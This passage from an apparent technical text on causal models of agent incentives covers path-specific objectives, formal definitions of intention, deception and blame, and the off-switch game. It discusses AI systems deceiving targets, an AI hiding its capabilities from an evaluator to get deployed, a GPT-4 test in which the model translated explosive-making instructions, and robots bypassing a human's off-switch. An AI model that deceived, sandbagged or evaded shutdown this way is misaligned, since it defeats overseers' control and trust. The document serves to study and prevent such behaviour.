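### What the graph leaves out

A designer can apply the criteria knowing only which variables affect which, without knowing any of the probabilities. Designers choose the inputs and the reward, so they already know some of these relationships and can use the criteria before there is a system to test. But the criteria don't show how strong an incentive is, or which of two conflicting incentives the agent will follow. Everitt and colleagues add that causal diagrams can't easily represent causal relationships that change over time.

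Measuring the strength of an incentive requires numbers, such as probabilities and payoffs. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) defines the value of information as a ratio, and calculates it as 2 for perfect information about whether a used car is good or a lemon. For instance, if the two are equally likely and the buyer earns 1 for buying a good car or declining a lemon, and 0 otherwise, she expects ½ without an inspection and 1 with one, a ratio of 2.

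The arrows must also be causal throughout the diagram. Suppose a button turns on a lamp, and the agent earns a reward if the lamp is lit. This can be drawn as a chain from button to lamp to reward, or with separate arrows from the button to the lamp and from the button to the reward. Both diagrams give the same lamp state and reward for every policy, so the same action is optimal in each. Only the chain shows that the agent has an incentive to control the lamp, but both diagrams count as causal influence diagrams under Heckerman and Shachter's weaker definition. Of the four concepts, only value of information doesn't need causal arrows.

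### Path-specific objectives

Rewarding predicted clicks is one case of a general method from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). The paper starts from the problem that designers often can't write down a reward for what they want to protect. For example, nobody can say which political opinions a recommender should encourage. Even a correct reward may be impossible to enforce if the agent can alter the mechanism that calculates it.

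They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and if an agent acting deliberately could easily cause harm through it. Instead of rewarding the right values of the delicate part, they remove the agent's incentive to control it. The agent maximises only the effect of its actions that does not pass through the delicate part. Up to a constant, the objective for an action $a$ is the expected value of

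$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

Here $Z$ is the delicate part, $\bar a$ is a default action and $\pi$ is the policy we expect the agent to follow later. We calculate the payoff as if the agent had taken action $a$ but the delicate part had developed as it would have under $\bar a$. In the graph, this removes every path from the decision to $Z$, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

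The recommender's choice of posts depends on the default. If the default is calm posts, the user's opinions count as moderate, and calm posts score 0.4 against 0.3 for polarising ones. If the default is polarising posts, her opinions count as partisan, and polarising posts score 0.6 against 0.2 for calm ones. The recommender has no incentive to change her opinions in either case, but with the second default it shows her polarising posts, which make her partisan.

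Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the default:

- The designers pick a policy they trust and simulate how the delicate part would develop under it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulator.
- They write down a rule for how the delicate part tends to develop naturally.
- They hold the delicate part fixed at its current or initial value. Rewarding clicks predicted from the user's original opinions is an example of this.

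In the first of their two experiments, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed takes the long path. If this second agent acts at random a tenth of the time, it occasionally pushes the person in by accident, and then it takes the short path. The path-specific objective removes the incentive to move the person as a means of reaching the ice cream, but the agent still adapts to where the person is.

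Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment simulates a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Good recommendations make users more active, and users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. They treat users' preferences as delicate but consider it acceptable to influence loyalty to the service. All three kinds of default slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully harming accuracy or appreciably changing how loyalty developed. The policy default did slightly better than the other two.

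However, preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were completely random, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift whether or not it has any incentive to cause it. The method therefore protects users only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed unless somebody aims to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that a system is stable, though a single counterexample can show that it is not. They think political opinions may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but note that this would fail if the posts that most interest a user, given her current views, happened to be the ones that radicalise her.

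Estimating the objective is difficult too. Suppose a recommendation makes a user more loyal, and her loyalty affects both later clicks and later preferences. To calculate the objective, we need her clicks given her loyalty after the recommendation, and her preferences given the loyalty she would have had after the default. No experiment can put her in both situations at once, so for tasks with several steps designers need a simulator or further assumptions about the noise. They also need a causal graph and some way to observe the delicate part, which is hard if it consists of beliefs. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate, which is an ethical choice.

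### Several decisions

The four criteria cover diagrams with one decision. One way to apply them to an agent that makes several decisions is to assume fixed rules for the later ones, which turns them into chance variables. Farquhar and colleagues do this when they calculate path-specific objectives.

The value of an observation can depend on how we assume the agent will make later decisions. Suppose an agent sees how a fair coin lands and answers yes or no. Later it remembers its answer but not the coin, and answers again. It earns 1 if its second answer is yes after heads or no after tails, and 0 otherwise. If we assume that it will always say yes the second time, it earns ½ on average whatever it says first, so seeing the coin is worth nothing. If we assume that it will repeat its first answer, it can earn 1 by first saying yes after heads and no after tails. Without seeing the coin it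 would average ½, so seeing the coin is worth ½.

We can avoid this by choosing the rules for all the decisions together, but then we need a different criterion for deciding which observations matter to the agent. Everitt and colleagues credit Lee and Bareinboim (2020) with one for agents that make several decisions.

### Incentives that depend on the equilibrium

Hammond and colleagues say that causal games can express incentives to control or respond to variables. If we fix the decision rules of all agents but one, the game becomes a single-agent diagram and the definitions above apply. But a game can have several equilibria, each giving us different rules to fix, so an incentive may exist in one equilibrium but not in another.

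An invented calculation for the job-market game illustrates this. The graph allows the worker to have an instrumental control incentive on the firm's decision, because a path runs from the worker's education through that decision to the worker's payoff.

Suppose first that the firm hires only graduates and everybody attends university. A hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4, but would get −1 if they attended and the firm responded as it would to a non-graduate. A lazy worker gets 3 in the first case and −2 in the second. The worker therefore has the incentive whether they are hard-working or lazy.

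Now suppose the firm hires everybody and nobody attends. The worker gets 5, and would still get 5 if the firm responded as it would to a graduate. The incentive disappears, although neither the graph nor the payoffs have changed.

A job is worth 5 to the worker, and education changes the worker's chance of getting one by the difference between the firm's two hiring probabilities. The size of the incentive in every equilibrium is therefore 5 times that difference.

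| Equilibrium | What the firm's response is worth to the worker | Incentive on the firm's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attends; the firm would hire a graduate with probability $q$ | $5(1-q)$, for staying away | yes, unless $q=1$ |
| Half of hard workers attend | 1, for attending | yes |
| Everybody attends; the firm would hire a non-graduate with probability $q\le 3/5$ | $5(1-q)$, so at least 2, for attending | yes |

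When nobody attends, the worker's incentive to influence the firm depends on how the firm would treat a graduate if one applied. Two equilibria can therefore look the same to an observer, who sees only non-graduates with jobs, even though the worker has a reason to influence the firm in only one of them.

We can ask whether an incentive exists in at least one rational outcome or in all of them. The worker's incentive exists in some but not all. A designer can rule it out by changing the graph. For example, if a public reform hides education from the firm, the path through the firm's decision disappears, and the worker can't have the incentive in any equilibrium.

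Response incentives have a further problem in games, because an agent has one only if every optimal policy responds to the variable. Hiring everybody is among the firm's best responses in every equilibrium of the job-market game. Education therefore has no value of information for the firm, and the firm has no response incentive on education or temperament. Yet in the equilibrium where half of the hard workers go to university, the firm hires every graduate and only four in five non-graduates. If it hired both groups at the same rate, no hard worker would go, so this equilibrium requires the firm to respond to education even though doing so does not increase its payoff.

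### Signalling and manipulation

An agent can influence another agent's decision in more than one way. Pfeffer and Gal studied reasoning patterns such as manipulation and signalling, and Hammond and colleagues argue that causal games cover the models behind that research. Two of the games we have already solved show how these patterns differ.

An agent signals when it knows something another agent cares about and its action affects what the other infers. The worker in the job-market game can do this by getting a degree. If half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones get degrees, a degree proves that the worker is hard-working. If everybody gets one, the firm learns nothing from it, but the worker still has an incentive to get one because the firm may reject non-graduates.

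Manipulation, in this technical sense, works by changing which action is best for the other agent, and doesn't require private information. In the warehouse game, robot two patrols if robot one moves quickly, because something may break, and stays put if robot one moves slowly. Robot one can therefore stop the patrol by slowing down. Robot one gets 2 when it moves quickly, but would get 4 if robot two responded as though robot one had moved slowly, so robot one has an instrumental control incentive on the patrol. Robot one has no such incentive in the equilibrium where robot two always patrols.

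The relevance graph shows that the worker's decision rule is relevant to the firm, but robot one's rule is irrelevant to robot two.

### When others know what an agent knows

The value of information also changes in a game, where extra information can make an agent worse off because the other agents may behave differently once they know it has the information. An agent with a single decision and no opponents can always ignore what it learns, so extra information never makes it worse off.

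In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, the follower can't see the leader's move. In equilibrium, the leader plays top and gets 2, and the follower plays left and gets 1. Suppose we let the follower see the leader's move but hold the leader's rule fixed. The leader always plays top, so the follower learns nothing and the observation is worth zero to the follower. But if the leader knows that the follower is watching, it will play bottom, because the follower will answer with right and the leader will get 3. The follower then gets 2 instead of 1, so the same observation is worth 1.

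With other payoffs, observing the leader's move can harm the follower. Suppose the follower gets 3 instead of 1 when the moves are top and left, and 1 instead of 2 when they are bottom and right. It still answers top with left and bottom with right, so the leader still switches to bottom once it knows that the follower is watching. The follower's payoff then falls from 3 to 1.

These are the post-policy and pre-policy versions of the same change to the diagram. A method that takes the other agents' behaviour as given measures only the post-policy version. For example, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) calculates how much a signal would improve an ideal decision-maker's expected payoff, given the information contained in other agents' decisions. It treats those decisions as signals with known probabilities. This works for a doctor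 who wants to know what a scan adds to a colleague's diagnosis, provided the colleague would make the same diagnosis whether or not the doctor had the scan.

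## Intention, deception and blame

An agent can have an incentive to control a variable without acting in order to control it. In the version of the recommender example where calm posts earn 0.4 and polarising the user would earn only 0.35, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, but they are not its reason for choosing calm posts. It would still choose calm posts if she were certain to stay moderate whatever she saw, since polarising posts would then earn only 0.3.

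*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an effect if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same effect. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even if he foresaw it.

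### The formal definition

This simple test fails when an agent has more reasons than it needs. Suppose Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her tax bill. Each benefit is worth 6 to her and the donation costs her 10, so she gains 8 by donating. If one benefit were certain anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 6, and she would still donate. If two were certain, keeping it would be worth 12, and she would no longer donate.

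Under the full definition, an agent therefore intends an effect if it belongs to a set of effects that would together have been enough, and no smaller part of that set would have been enough. Alice intends all three benefits because each belongs to such a set. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend to, because it belongs to no such set.

The definition also has to exclude effects that happen by luck. Suppose a spy sends signals that lead enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to choose the fatal direction anyway, the spy didn't intentionally cause its destruction. We therefore fix an effect only in some settings, where a setting is a complete set of values for the noise variables.

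Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$ in a structural causal model with one decision. Let $\mathbf Y$ be a set of variables, and let $\mathbf W$ list the settings in which we fix each of them at the value it would have under $\pi$. The agent intentionally causes the value of $O$ in setting $e$ if some $\mathbf Y$ contains $O$, the settings for $O$ include $e$, and some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

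$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\mathcal U]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[\mathcal U_{\mathbf Y_{\pi}|\mathbf W}\big]$$

while no smaller choice of variables or settings does. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the effects in $\mathbf Y$ were certain. The alternative must come from a reference set, which the analyst chooses.

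Intention is defined relative to the agent's own model of the world. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't know the pedestrian is his uncle, so he doesn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over.

Ward and colleagues prove that, in an agent's own model, its decision is always a cause of whatever it intentionally brings about, so it can't intend something it believes it can't affect. They also prove that a graph allows an agent to intend a variable's value exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the agent's utility. Instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion, so a designer who removes every such path rules out both the intention and the incentive. How the two concepts differ depends on the model's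 probabilities and utilities.

The definition is meant to cover means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If the result of one of these steps were already guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, so under this definition it intends each of them.

But this argument works only if the agent has an option that leaves out the step. In the original version of the recommender example, a partisan user clicks on polarising posts with probability 0.6, so the recommender polarises her. If she were certain to become partisan anyway, calm posts would earn 0.2 and polarising ones still 0.6. The recommender would still choose polarising posts, so by the definition it doesn't intend to change her opinions, even though it chooses those posts only because they change her opinions.

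A more detailed model corrects this. Suppose the recommender chooses early posts, which shape the user's opinions, and later posts, which earn the clicks. It could then show calm posts early and polarising ones later. That alternative would be just as good if the user were certain to become partisan, so the recommender now does intend the change in the user's opinions. An analyst who treats a whole series of posts as a single action could miss an intention to manipulate.

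### An earlier definition

Much of this comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which uses almost the same test to define when an agent intends to *affect* a variable. The agent intends to *bring about* a particular value if it also considers that value possible and no other possible value would give the agent higher expected utility. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

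Ward and colleagues object to the requirement that the intended value be the best one. Suppose a recommender is rewarded for viewing time and earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running, but can't influence whether she falls asleep. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends her to watch only when she falls asleep, because that is the best outcome. Under the newer one, it intends her to watch when its choice of content makes her watch, but not when she falls asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed a similar difficulty. It seems odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, so they suggest saying that the person "hopes" to win.

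Both definitions depend on the reference set. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a philanthropist can support 5 schools and 4 clinics, or 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either option has an overhead of 1, so he chooses the first, which has a net value of 8.

If we compare his choice with the other programme, he seems to intend only to help schools, because the other programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 if help for 5 schools were certain. If we compare his choice with doing nothing, which is worth 0, he intends to help both schools and clinics. Adding the schools alone would raise the value of doing nothing to 5, and adding the clinics alone would raise it to 4, so only both together are enough to match his choice.

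Whether someone intended an outcome also depends on which variables the model uses. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, that person counts as intending the trolley to hit him but didn't intend him to die. If one variable covers both, they intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence on the model, and think the single variable suits a person who can't imagine the man surviving.

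### Inferring intention from behaviour

We can rarely inspect an AI system's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore also define intention by behaviour. Let $\Gamma(\mathcal M)$ be the policy that a system adopts in environment $\mathcal M$. The system behaviourally intends the effects in $\mathbf Y$ if it changes its policy once they are certain,

$$\Gamma(\mathcal M)\neq\Gamma(\mathcal M_{\mathbf Y_{\pi}|\mathbf W})$$

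and again no smaller choice of variables or settings produces a change. We can apply this test without knowing the system's goals.

The behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the system chooses an optimal policy after every possible intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher payoff. Few real systems meet these conditions. A thermostat that stops heating once the room is warm passes the behavioural test for intending a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, but reply that it suits systems better the more closely they resemble rational agents.

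Ward and colleagues first apply the test to agents other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left and collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent had trained with coins in many places. It stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin. Applying the full definition would require testing every smaller set of effects, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible in practice.

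They also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by adding sentences to its prompts. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. It had therefore intended the user to seek help, according to the definition.

In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana. If the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. When they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it worked towards "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it.

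The last test produced an awkward result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the prompt added that the user already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations:

- GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the added sentence named it. In that case, like Louis, it didn't intend the result.
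- It may have known all along, and the sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In that case it may have intended the result.

On either explanation, the added sentence did more than make an outcome certain. The ambulance test could have the same problem, and one changed answer can't rule that out. The comparison with the apple is stronger evidence, because it shows that GPT-4 didn't stop hinting just because the user had named a fruit. These demonstrations use individual conversations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 behaves this way. Ward and colleagues also say it is unclear how far language models fit the assumptions of their theory.

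### Deception

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward, Toni and colleagues, uses intention to define deception in structural causal games. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if

1. the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
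3. the signaller does not believe the proposition.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. We can therefore test for belief by changing what the agent observes and seeing how it responds.

The example is a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this action and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack and, separately, 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one.

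| Signaller | Target attacks | Target holds off |
|---|---|---|
| strong, defends | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| strong, retreats | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| weak, defends | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| weak, retreats | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. The target does not attack when the signaller defends, because 90 per cent of the signallers it sees are strong.

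Suppose the signaller is weak. The target holds off, as it would if it observed a strong signaller, but it would attack if it observed a weak one. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. If the target were certain to hold off, a weak signaller could retreat and get 3, so the signaller intentionally causes the target to hold off. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend either way. All three conditions hold, so the signaller deceives the target.

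In some games, we can rule out deception from the graph alone. Deception requires the signaller to intentionally cause the target's decision, which is possible only if a directed path runs from the signaller's decision through the target's decision to the signaller's utility. A target that observes whether the proposition is true also can't have a false belief about it in this sense, so an arrow from the signaller's type to the target's decision would prevent deception about the type.

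An agent can still try to deceive. In the evaluation game from Foxabbott and colleagues, the evaluator sees an AI system's true capabilities, but the system wrongly thinks that she sees only its report. It may try to hide its capabilities to be deployed, but it does not deceive her.

### Belief without conviction

The definition of belief depends on how an agent acts, not on how likely it thinks a proposition is. In the job-market game, the firm makes an offer whenever the chance that an applicant is hard-working is above 1/3. When nobody goes to university, the firm knows that half of all applicants are lazy, but it hires every applicant. It would also hire an applicant it had observed to be hard-working, and would reject one it had observed to be lazy. By the definition, the firm therefore believes that each applicant is hard-working.

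This affects what counts as deception. Suppose everybody attends university and the firm hires only graduates. A lazy worker who gets a degree counts as deceiving the firm, even though the firm knows that half of all graduates are lazy. In the ordinary sense, the firm is taking a risk and nobody has fooled it. In this game and in the war game, the deception consists of hiding information that would have changed the other agent's decision.

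Under the definition, an agent can also lack beliefs that it seems to have. The weak signaller has observed that it is weak, but it would defend whatever its type, so its behaviour shows no belief about its type. It still counts as a deceiver because the third condition requires only that it not believe the false proposition.

Ward and colleagues defend behavioural definitions of intention as a way to describe AI systems precisely in familiar words without settling contested questions about their inner states. That is a reasonable aim for an audit of what a system does. But defining terms by behaviour means that "belief" here is closer to what the agent is prepared to act on than to what it thinks is probably true.

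### When several equilibria fit

The war game has another kind of equilibrium, in which the signaller always retreats and the target would attack anyone who defends. A strong signaller gets 2 by retreating and would get 1 by defending. The target doesn't attack those who retreat, because most signallers are strong, so it again has a false belief about a weak one.

But a weak signaller would also retreat under the honest policy of doing what suits its type. Its action makes no difference compared with that policy, so it doesn't intentionally cause the target to hold off, and there is no deception. This equilibrium is less plausible, since a strong signaller has more reason than a weak one to defend, but it is still a Nash equilibrium. As with incentives, we may have to ask whether a game has deception in some rational outcomes or in all of them.

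The definition also fits agents that randomise in equilibrium poorly, because they are always indifferent between the actions they randomise over. In the job-market equilibrium where half of the hard workers attend, a hard worker gets 4 with or without a degree. Staying away is as good as attending even before we make any effect certain, so the smallest sufficient set of effects is empty. Under the definition, a worker who attends therefore does not intend to get a job by attending, compared with staying away.

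### Preventing deception

Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways to train a signaller not to deceive. One is a path-specific objective, which trains the signaller as though its action could not affect the target's decision. The other is shielding, which starts from a policy known to be safe, checks each better policy for deception in every possible setting, and adopts only those that pass.

In the war game, both methods produced the honest policy. Against the target's fixed rule, the signaller averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 by being honest, only 0.1 less than the 2.9 it averages by deceiving.

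In their other game, the target bets on which of three numbers is correct, and only the signaller can see the answer. The signaller gains when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. Without a safeguard, the signaller learned to mislead the target on those occasions, and trusting it was still the target's best strategy. With shielding, the signaller reported the correct number every time. With the path-specific objective, it learned nothing, because it could earn a reward only by influencing the target.

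The games are small enough to solve by hand, and the target's policy stayed fixed. Checking every setting may be intractable in a larger game. Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and note that shielding needs a safe initial policy and may not reach a good policy.

### Broader definitions and later evidence

Surveys of AI deception use looser definitions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They argue that several systems of the time, including language models and Meta's game-playing system CICERO, had learned to deceive people. Their definition doesn't mention what the system believes. A chatbot that repeats a false claim because users like it, and also acts as though the claim were true, could therefore count as deceptive under their definition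 but not under the causal one.

Another survey, *AI Deception* (2025), describes deception as an empirically demonstrated risk in language models, AI agents and emerging frontier systems. It defines deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system, and claims that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. A path in a causal graph can't support such a strong claim. The war game would have the same graph if a weak signaller valued retreating at 3 instead of 1, but the signaller would then retreat even though the target would attack.

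### Blame for one agent

An agent can deserve blame for something it didn't intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by how much the agent could have reduced the chance of a bad outcome, and at what cost. If the agent took action $a$, its degree of blameworthiness for outcome $\varphi$ is

$$\max_{a'}\;\max\big(0,\,P(\varphi\mid do(a))-P(\varphi\mid do(a'))\big)\cdot\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

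Here $c$ is the cost of an action, and $N$ is a number larger than any of these costs. The larger $N$ is, the less cost reduces blame.

Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it lowers the sixth person's probability of death to 0.2 but doesn't help the other five. If pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, someone who fails to pull it has a degree of blame of 0.8 for the sixth death and none for the other five. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, the size of that sacrifice brings his blame for Tom's death close to zero.

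The probabilities can come from the beliefs the agent ought to have had, rather than the agent's own. We use these for a drunk driver, for example, because he may believe that he is safe.

A case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt tests the definition of blame. Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones could not have changed the outcome, so his degree of blame is zero, although he caused the death and intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result but consider such certainty unrealistic. If there was any real chance that Black would have failed, Jones has some blame. They also treat blame as only one part of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention.

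### Blame for groups

The single-agent definition of blame fails when many people contribute to a harm. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen who share a lake where the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. They all overfish because each expects the others to. No fisherman could have saved the fish alone, so each has almost no blame under this definition.

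Causation doesn't have this problem. Kerkhove and colleagues' result implies that any 91 of the 100 fishermen together caused the collapse, because they could have prevented it by holding back even while the other nine overfished. But the result doesn't show how much blame each fisherman deserves.

Friedenberg and Halpern first assign blame to groups. They use the same formula, but compare what happened with what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and take into account how hard coordinating would have been. The group deserves a lot of blame if the fishermen could easily have agreed on fines, but little if no two of them shared a language.

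They then divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing costs or benefits. A member's share is the amount they add to the group's blame when members join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of joining. This is the only rule under which the shares add up to the group's blame, members' names don't affect their shares, and a member who adds more to every group never gets a smaller share.

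In their example, a committee of seven rejects a bill that needed four votes. One member who voted no believed that each of the others would vote yes with probability 0.6. She thought that each member who applied social pressure would raise this probability by 5 percentage points, at a cost of 100, and that changing her own vote would cost 2,000. The other rows of the table change one detail at a time, and each case uses the member's own beliefs.

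| What differs | Group's blame | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| changing her vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| pressure adds 3 points per person | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| pressure costs 150 per person | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| others vote yes with probability 0.4 | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| she voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

In the first row, the bill passes with probability 0.544 if nobody does anything and 0.998 if all seven apply pressure. The difference is 0.453 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. The pressure costs 700. If we take $N$ to be 5,000, which reproduces the published figures for the group, the group's blame is 0.453 × (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.390.

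When pressure is less effective, the group's blame falls but the member's share rises, because her own vote matters more. Even a member who voted yes is partly to blame, since she could have pressured the others.

Some philosophers deny that we can always divide blame like this. Friedenberg and Halpern cite one who compares a group's guilt to the taste of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount of taste in each. On that view, the members' shares of blame don't have to add up to the group's blame.

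### Blame when others can respond

These definitions compare actions, but an agent can also cause harm through how others respond to its policy. Hammond and colleagues suggest using pre-policy changes to capture such harm. If one agent's change of policy leaves another with only harmful rational responses, the first may deserve some of the blame.

The job-market game shows the difference. Suppose everybody attends university because the firm hires only graduates, and we ask whether the firm is to blame for the cost of study. If we compare this with the firm secretly hiring everybody, its blame is zero, because the workers would have attended anyway. If we compare it with the firm publicly committing to hire everybody, its blame is 1, because nobody would have attended and the firm would have earned ½ with or without the commitment.

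The higher figure assumes that the firm could have made a commitment that workers believed. Blame can also be a range if workers have several rational responses. For example, the firm's policy can be compared with a public commitment to hire every graduate and three in five non-graduates. Under that commitment, hard workers would still attend, but lazy ones would be indifferent between attending and not. Attendance could fall by anything from nothing to a half, so the firm's blame relative to this alternative is anywhere from 0 to ½.

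## Shutdown and human control as a game

A person who can switch off a robot can prevent harm only if the robot doesn't interfere with the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would have a reason not to interfere. The robot can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow or stop it. Its goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it doesn't know exactly what they are.

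### The off-switch game as a causal game

Suppose the action is worth 5 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4 (the numbers are invented). The human knows which value it has, but the robot doesn't. Both receive that value if the action happens and 0 otherwise. If the robot defers, the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad.

The MAID has a chance variable $V$ for the action's value, decisions $D^R$ for the robot and $D^H$ for the human, and a utility variable for each agent. Arrows run from $V$ and $D^R$ into $D^H, because the human sees the value and whether the robot has deferred. No arrow runs from $V$ to $D^R$, because the robot does not see the value. Arrows run from $V$, $D^R$ and $D^H$ into both utility variables. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty in the same way, as a random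 draw by nature that only the human sees.

The expected payoffs are the same for both:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{act: }&0.6\times5+0.4\times(-5)=1\\ \text{switch off: }&0\\ \text{defer: }&0.6(1-e)\times5+0.4e\times(-5)=3-5e\end{aligned}$$

The robot therefore defers if $e$ is below 0.4 and acts if it is above.

In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the human's decision rule to the robot's, because the value of deferring depends on how the human decides. But the human sees both the action's value and what the robot did, so her best choice in any situation doesn't depend on the robot's rule, and we can solve her decision first.

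The game also has a worse Nash equilibrium, in which the human makes no accidental errors but her rule is to stop every action. The robot then gets 1 by acting and 0 by deferring, so it never defers. Her rule is therefore never applied, and she loses nothing by keeping it. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium, because a human who was asked about a good action would do better to allow it. From here on, we assume that she follows the best rule except when she errs.

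The human might also change her rule, and the effect depends on whether the robot knows. Suppose $e=0.1$, so the robot defers and both expect 2.5. If the human announces that she will stop every action (a pre-policy intervention), she loses control of the robot, because it acts without asking, and both expect 1. If she adopts the same rule secretly (a post-policy intervention), the robot still defers, so she keeps control, but it never gets to act and both get 0.

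Now suppose, again with $e=0.1$ and the human's usual rule, that the robot deferred and the human stopped the action. What would have happened if the robot had acted? The action was good and she stopped it with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or bad and she stopped it with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Given that she stopped it, it was therefore good with probability 0.06/0.42 = 1/7, and acting would have yielded on average

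$$\tfrac17\times5+\tfrac67\times(-5)=-\tfrac{25}{7}\approx-3.57$$

Before the human decided, the robot expected 1 from acting. Her decision to stop the action is evidence that it was bad.

### Why uncertainty can make a robot defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to defer, $\Delta$, as the payoff from deferring minus the payoff from the better of the other two options. If the human never errs,

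$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb E[V\mid V>0]\,P(V>0),\;\mathbb E[-V\mid V<0]\,P(V<0)\big\}$$

In the example, deferring gains the robot 3 over switching off, because the good actions go ahead, and 2 over acting, because the bad ones don't. Its incentive to defer is the smaller of these gains, 2. The incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The theorem is a form of the rule that free information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off.

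The result requires the human's decision to depend on the action's value. If we delete the arrow from $V$ to $D^H$ and let her stop actions at random with probability $s$, as a power cut might, deferring is worth $(1-s)\times1$, which is never more than acting is worth.

For a human who makes errors, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that separates these two effects. Suppose the robot's belief about $V$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the human allows an action worth $v$ with probability $\pi(v)$. Then

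$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(V)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

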